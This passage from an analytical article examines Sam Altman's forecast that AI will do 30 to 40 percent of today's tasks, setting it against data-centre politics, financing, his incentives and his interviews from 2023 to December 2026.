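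Voters elsewhere were also turning against data centres. *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026 after campaigning for curbs on construction, and that voters approved dozens of local measures to limit AI infrastructure. Two days later, OpenAI promised to publish its building plans in advance, stop using non-disclosure agreements with local officials and reduce its power use when the grid is under strain. It also repeated an earlier pledge to pay for all the electricity and grid upgrades its sites require. *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that the company was discussing whether to revise the capacity it expects for 2027.

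Financing is also becoming harder. *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips* (Hoffman, 2026) describes growing fear and exasperation among the boom's lenders. OpenAI had already given up an expansion at Abilene and a site in Norway, and paused a British project because of energy costs. The capacity doesn't always disappear when a site is cancelled. Microsoft took over the land next to the Abilene campus for a 900-megawatt project, and OpenAI moved its own planned capacity elsewhere.

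These obstacles matter most if the prediction has a deadline. Five of the seven sites are not expected to be complete until the end of 2028, so a two-year delay would leave them little time to contribute by the end of 2030. Altman gave no date, and "the not very distant future" allows for a delay of a few years. Companies can also build data centres in other countries, since an accountant in Ohio can use a model running almost anywhere. In August 2026, Altman asked German politicians to create the right conditions for OpenAI data centres in Germany, according to n-tv's *OpenAI expandiert nach Berlin* (2026).

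### Altman's interest in a large number

OpenAI needs other people's money to build on this scale, and a forecast that AI will do a third of the economy's tasks helps justify the spending. OpenAI describes its business as a flywheel, in which more computing leads to better models, more use and more revenue, which pays for more computing. Investors have to believe that use will grow before they pay for the computing. By October 2026, they were uneasy enough that OpenAI tried to reassure them with a revenue target, as Rao (2026) reports in *OpenAI tries to reassure investors with annualized revenue target*.

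Some of the deals are circular, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge demand. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it and SoftBank were investing $1 billion in SB Energy. OpenAI also leased a data centre from SB Energy, and SB Energy became a major customer of OpenAI.

A motive to exaggerate doesn't show that a forecast is wrong. Someone who sincerely believed that AI would soon do a third of today's tasks would also want to build enormous data centres. Altman's interests don't all favour a large number, either, because a figure that attracts an investor may alarm a voter who is about to decide on a data centre. And his warning to chipmakers in November 2026 is hard to explain if he always tries to make demand look high, though a large buyer may also gain from reminding its suppliers that it has a choice.

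The objection is a reason not to treat Altman's confidence as evidence. We lose little by setting it aside, because he offered no data for the figure and said only that he could easily imagine it. The surveys of how people use AI and the tests of what it can do are just as informative whether or not we trust his judgment.

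## What has Altman said about AI and work since?

In news reports on about ten interviews and talks he gave between December 2025 and December 2026, Altman neither repeated nor retracted the 30 to 40 percent figure. He speaks in public often, so he may have used it again elsewhere. Over that period he grew more confident about what AI models can do but more cautious about how quickly they will change work.

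### Two statements from before the interview

In June 2023, Altman told an audience in India that AI was better at tasks than at whole jobs. According to Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says A.I. tools are ‘very good at doing tasks’*, a programmer could give AI about a minute's work at a time, and Altman expected it to move on to ten-minute tasks and then to hour-long ones. The programmer would still have to work out how the pieces fitted together, though Altman thought AI might eventually learn that too.

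He was already more worried about the speed of change than about the amount. People can adapt to almost any change in the labour market over two generations, he said, but a very fast change would require governments to rethink the "socioeconomic contract". He also thought that making every software developer three times as efficient would not come close to meeting the world's demand for software. In the terms of the tax-return example, he was assuming an elasticity well above 1.

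In February 2025, about a week after OpenAI released Deep Research, Altman discussed it on The Times's technology podcast. The AI Corner, a newsletter, quotes his "vibes based estimate" that this one ChatGPT feature, which searches for information and writes reports, "does about 5% of all tasks in the economy today".

Altman must have meant that Deep Research could do 5 percent of the tasks in the economy, since it can't have been doing that many a week after its release. In the survey by Bick and colleagues that month, all generative AI together saved American workers 1.6 percent of their hours. Altman was also loose about what counts as a task in the economy, since one of his examples was comparing baby cribs, which most parents do unpaid.

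He may have spoken just as loosely in Berlin seven months later, though the stricter reading, in which people hand the work over, fits the rest of that interview better. The later figure may also have been a guess, since he called the 5 percent estimate one and nothing suggests that he had better data the second time.

### Pay and entry-level jobs

On 11 March 2026, at the investment firm BlackRock's infrastructure summit in Washington, Altman talked about workers' bargaining power. He said capitalism has depended on some balance between labour and capital, and that this changes if "it's hard in many of our current jobs to outwork a GPU", the kind of chip that runs AI. He didn't think anyone knew what to do about it. *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Altman expected the next few years to be "a painful adjustment", although in December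 2025 he had called himself "not a long-term jobs doomer".

Altman gave no figures, but his prediction can be used to estimate how large the shift could be. Acemoglu puts labour's share of value added at 53.5 percent in the industries exposed to AI. If AI did 35 percent of that labour at almost no cost, and neither prices nor the remaining workers' wages changed, labour's share would fall to about 35 percent and the owners of firms would get the rest. Competition would pass some of the owners' gain on to customers through lower prices, and new work would restore some of the wages.

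At the same summit he said that people would very soon trust AI agents with tasks lasting several days or weeks. In 2023 he had been talking about one-minute tasks. He also thought that there could be more cognitive capacity inside data centres than outside them by late 2028. This is one of the few dated forecasts he made in this period, but it doesn't date the 30 to 40 percent, because firms and private users could use most of that capacity for things nobody is paid to do today.

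Eleven weeks later, in late May, he sounded much less worried. He told a Commonwealth Bank of Australia summit in Sydney by video that he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level office jobs by then, and was "delighted to be wrong". eWeek's *Sam Altman Pushes Back on AI ‘Jobs Apocalypse’ Predictions* (2026) quotes him saying his "intuitions were just off". Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026) presented his doubt that AI would cause a "jobs apocalypse" as the main point of the talk.

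Altman was comparing events with his own expectations, so his remark doesn't mean that entry-level workers were unaffected. The Stanford study of payroll records shows falling employment among the youngest workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. He also wasn't correcting the Welt interview, since he hadn't told Burgard that entry-level jobs would disappear quickly. The prediction he was giving up must date from some other occasion, or he never made it in public.

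He said this was because many jobs have a "human part". He had once let AI handle all his Slack and email messages, but went back to answering some himself because people care about their dealings with other people. He couldn't imagine handing that over to AI "anytime soon", though it takes up a huge amount of his time.

OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) had made a similar argument a month earlier. It sorts 921 American occupations, covering 148 million jobs, by whether they face automation, reorganisation, growth or little change. It argues that AI may be able to do many of an occupation's tasks without eliminating the occupation, because customers want a person, somebody has to be accountable, or lower prices bring in more work.

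Altman said much the same to a class at Stanford, in a talk that was online in Chinese translation by mid-June. 李 reports in *奥特曼：廉价Token重塑创业规则*, an article for the financial site Wallstreetcn, that Altman said he had always been optimistic that people would find new things to do, and now thought the short-term disruption might be smaller than he had expected. He also said that a founder could now pay for an AI system to do what used to take a hundred excellent engineers.

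### The singularity and the four-hour week

"We are now, like, in the singularity," Altman said on the podcast Relentless in late July 2026. The word usually means the point at which machines overtake human intelligence and technological progress becomes impossible to predict. In a June 2025 blog post, Altman instead described it as a gradual transformation in which people get used to each new AI ability while daily life goes on. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, points out that under this definition every new ability could count as another sign that the singularity has arrived. There is nothing to measure that would test Altman's claim, and it doesn't imply that AI will do any particular share of tasks.

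Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the singularity had not arrived, because AI still wasn't setting its own goals or sustaining itself.

On the same podcast Altman doubted that AI would give people more leisure. Tangermann (2026), in *Sam Altman Says Even the Power of AI Will Never Lead to…*, quotes him as saying that society never gets "the promise of the four-hour work week", and that he didn't expect AI to change that. Many readers will have seen this misreported as a four-day week, as in a headline in the German games magazine GameStar. The text of that article, *»Wir werden uns beschweren, aber heimlich glücklich sein«* (2026), correctly gives four hours and traces the phrase to a bestseller by Tim Ferriss.

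For people to cut a 40-hour week to four days without losing output, AI would have to do 20 percent of the work. For them to cut it to four hours, AI would have to do 90 percent. At 35 percent, the middle of Altman's range, people could produce as much as they do now in 26 hours, or just over three days. His prediction would therefore make a four-day week possible without losing output, but he doesn't expect people to choose one. He thinks they'll be "much busier" than they imagined because, as GameStar explains his reasoning, they always strive for progress and compete with each other.

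If he is right about that, people will fill the freed hours with other work, as he told Burgard. Tangermann objects that employees often don't get to choose, and that AI is already making many of them work harder. Altman's argument from human nature doesn't resolve this objection, because an employer can decide what happens to a saved hour regardless of what the employee prefers.

### "Too ambitious on timelines"

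Altman changed his mind most clearly in an interview with the podcaster David Senra on 23 August 2026. When GPT-4 came out in 2023, he had expected it to disrupt the software business quickly, but he admitted that it hadn't. "The economy just has so much inertia," he said, because people keep doing the same things and buying from the same companies. He was grateful for this, since it would make the transition "smoother and slower", but he concluded that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines". The quotations are from The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*.

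He compared the situation to that of Blockbuster, the video rental chain, whose customers kept driving to its shops after Netflix had begun posting DVDs to people's homes. He also blamed AI companies, calling the lack of an AI equivalent of the iPhone mostly "a product failure". Smartphones had most of the necessary technology before the iPhone, he said, but nobody had put it together in a way that changed people's habits.

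虎嗅网's *Sam Altman：我们高估了AI改变世界的速度* (2026), a fuller Chinese version of the interview, adds another reason. Altman said he now felt held back by how little AI knew about him and his work. He has no time to read every internal message and customer story, so he wanted an agent that could do that and advise him on decisions. Tests of AI on real work point to the same problem, since models do better when somebody has written down all the context.

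Altman again used himself as an example. He has Codex, OpenAI's agent for working on a computer, and knows it could clear his inbox and to-do list faster. But he still pastes text between messaging apps and looks for the least painful email to open, because part of him believes that this is what work is.

In May Altman said he answered messages himself because people matter to him. In August he attributed much the same behaviour to habit. Both explanations may be true, but they affect his prediction differently. A habit delays delegation until people get better products or younger colleagues, whereas a lasting preference for dealing with a person would permanently keep some tasks from being delegated to AI, lowering the share of tasks it ever does.

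Altman didn't say how much longer he now expects things to take. The Next Web notes that he also didn't say which of OpenAI's forecasts he considers wrong, so it's unclear whether he would count his remark to Burgard among them.

### From September to December 2026

Less than two weeks after the Senra interview came out, Altman described the models in much stronger terms. At a G20 meeting of innovation ministers in North Carolina in early September, just before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, he told Axios that models were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities". He also expected that, from then on, companies would release models only as fast as they could learn to control them.

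Altman also told Axios that anyone starting a company now has "genius-level employees in every area of expertise". He had met a man who used GPT-5.6 to write software for a niche in a small industry and sold it to 50 customers for about $500 a month. Altman said the product wouldn't exist without AI, because hiring engineers would have cost millions. This is the kind of new work he had promised Burgard, and it doesn't count towards the 30 to 40 percent. Axios doubted that many people would do the same, because most lack the time or skill to start a business on the side.

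In an interview that Fortune published on 15 September, editor-in-chief Alyson Shontell defined artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms humans at most economically viable work and asked Altman whether he agreed. He did, but he warned against getting too hung up on definitions, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). "Most" means more than half, so AI that met this definition could do more than the 30 to 40 percent he gave Burgard. But AI could meet the definition without anyone using it.

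He came closest to repeating the Welt prediction in October, in an interview with Stanford's business school. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his ‘chronic disappointment’ in Gen Z*, quotes him saying it was "totally true" that AI would do "huge numbers of tasks that people do today" better, cheaper and faster. He said AI would entirely take over "wide swaths" of current jobs, at least in their present form, but cautioned that this would happen more slowly than many people expect.

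As in Berlin, he was talking about today's tasks and gave no date. He was firmer this time that it would happen, having told Burgard only that he could easily imagine it. But "huge numbers" is vaguer than "30, 40%" and could never be proved wrong.

The most recent interview is with the venture capital firm a16z, which released it on its podcast around 7 December. "We are on the eve of the singularity," Altman said, although in July he had described himself as already in it. According to 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜* (2026), he said that retraining people is always hard, but that they find AI easier to learn than any earlier technology. He said a child or an 85-year-old who has never used it can do something impressive within minutes. This fits what he told Senra if starting to use AI is easy but reorganising one's work around it is hard, which is the pattern surveys of American workers show.

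He also expected AI to make things so cheap that GDP might fall while society became far richer, an idea he had raised in March. That could happen to GDP measured in current prices. Economists' growth forecasts usually refer to real GDP, which is adjusted for price changes, so cheaper goods alone don't reduce it. If Altman is right about prices, a fall in current-price GDP would not show that AI had failed to raise output.

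### Has his forecast changed?

The table sets what Altman said about the abilities of AI beside what he said about its effects on work.

| Date | Occasion | What AI can do | What happens to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Event in India | One-minute tasks | Some jobs go and better ones come, but speed could be a problem |
| September 2025 | Welt interview | "In many ways" smarter than he is | AI does 30 to 40 percent of today's tasks in the "not very distant future" |
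| March 2026 | BlackRock summit | Soon, tasks lasting weeks | A few painful years |
| May 2026 | Sydney summit | Not the human part of many jobs | Fewer entry-level jobs lost than he expected |
| August 2026 | David Senra's podcast | As smart as the smartest people, and soon smarter | Change is slower than he expected |
| September 2026 | Axios interview | "Superhuman" in many ways | New small businesses |
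| October 2026 | Stanford interview | Huge numbers of today's tasks | Slower than many people expect |

The two columns can both be right because they concern different parts of the task share. Better models increase how much of each task people could hand over to AI. Inertia affects how many people use AI for the task and how much of it they do hand over. The evidence has changed in the same way as his opinions. AI's scores on whole freelance projects have risen steeply since the Welt interview, while the working time that AI saves Americans has grown slowly.

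His audiences may also have influenced what he said. He spoke of multi-week tasks to people who finance data centres, and of the human part of work to a bank's guests. OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to sell shares to the public, which gives it reason to calm voters as well as excite investors. But he also gave the cautious view of timing to podcasters and students, and he admitted a mistake, which is some evidence that he means it.

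His caution weakens the phrase "not very distant future" but doesn't contradict it, because the phrase gives no date. He was wrong about software by at least three years, and software is the business where people use AI most. If he had 2030 in mind when he spoke to Burgard, a mistake of the same size would move the date to 2033, and slower industries could take longer. But by the time of the Welt interview he had seen two and a half years of slow change after GPT-4, so he may have allowed for some of the delay.

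Altman's later remarks cast more doubt on the timing of his prediction than on the figure. Only his remarks about the human part of work give any reason to think that AI will end up doing less than 30 percent of today's tasks, and he has never said how much of the economy that part covers.

By December he was also proposing to slow AI down. He told a16z that companies needed shared limits on how fast and how far they develop AI, so that people can still understand and control it. He described himself as an accelerationist by nature and said he regretted the conclusion. Such limits might delay better models, but they would do less to delay AI doing 30 to 40 percent of tasks, because existing models can already do far more work than people give them.
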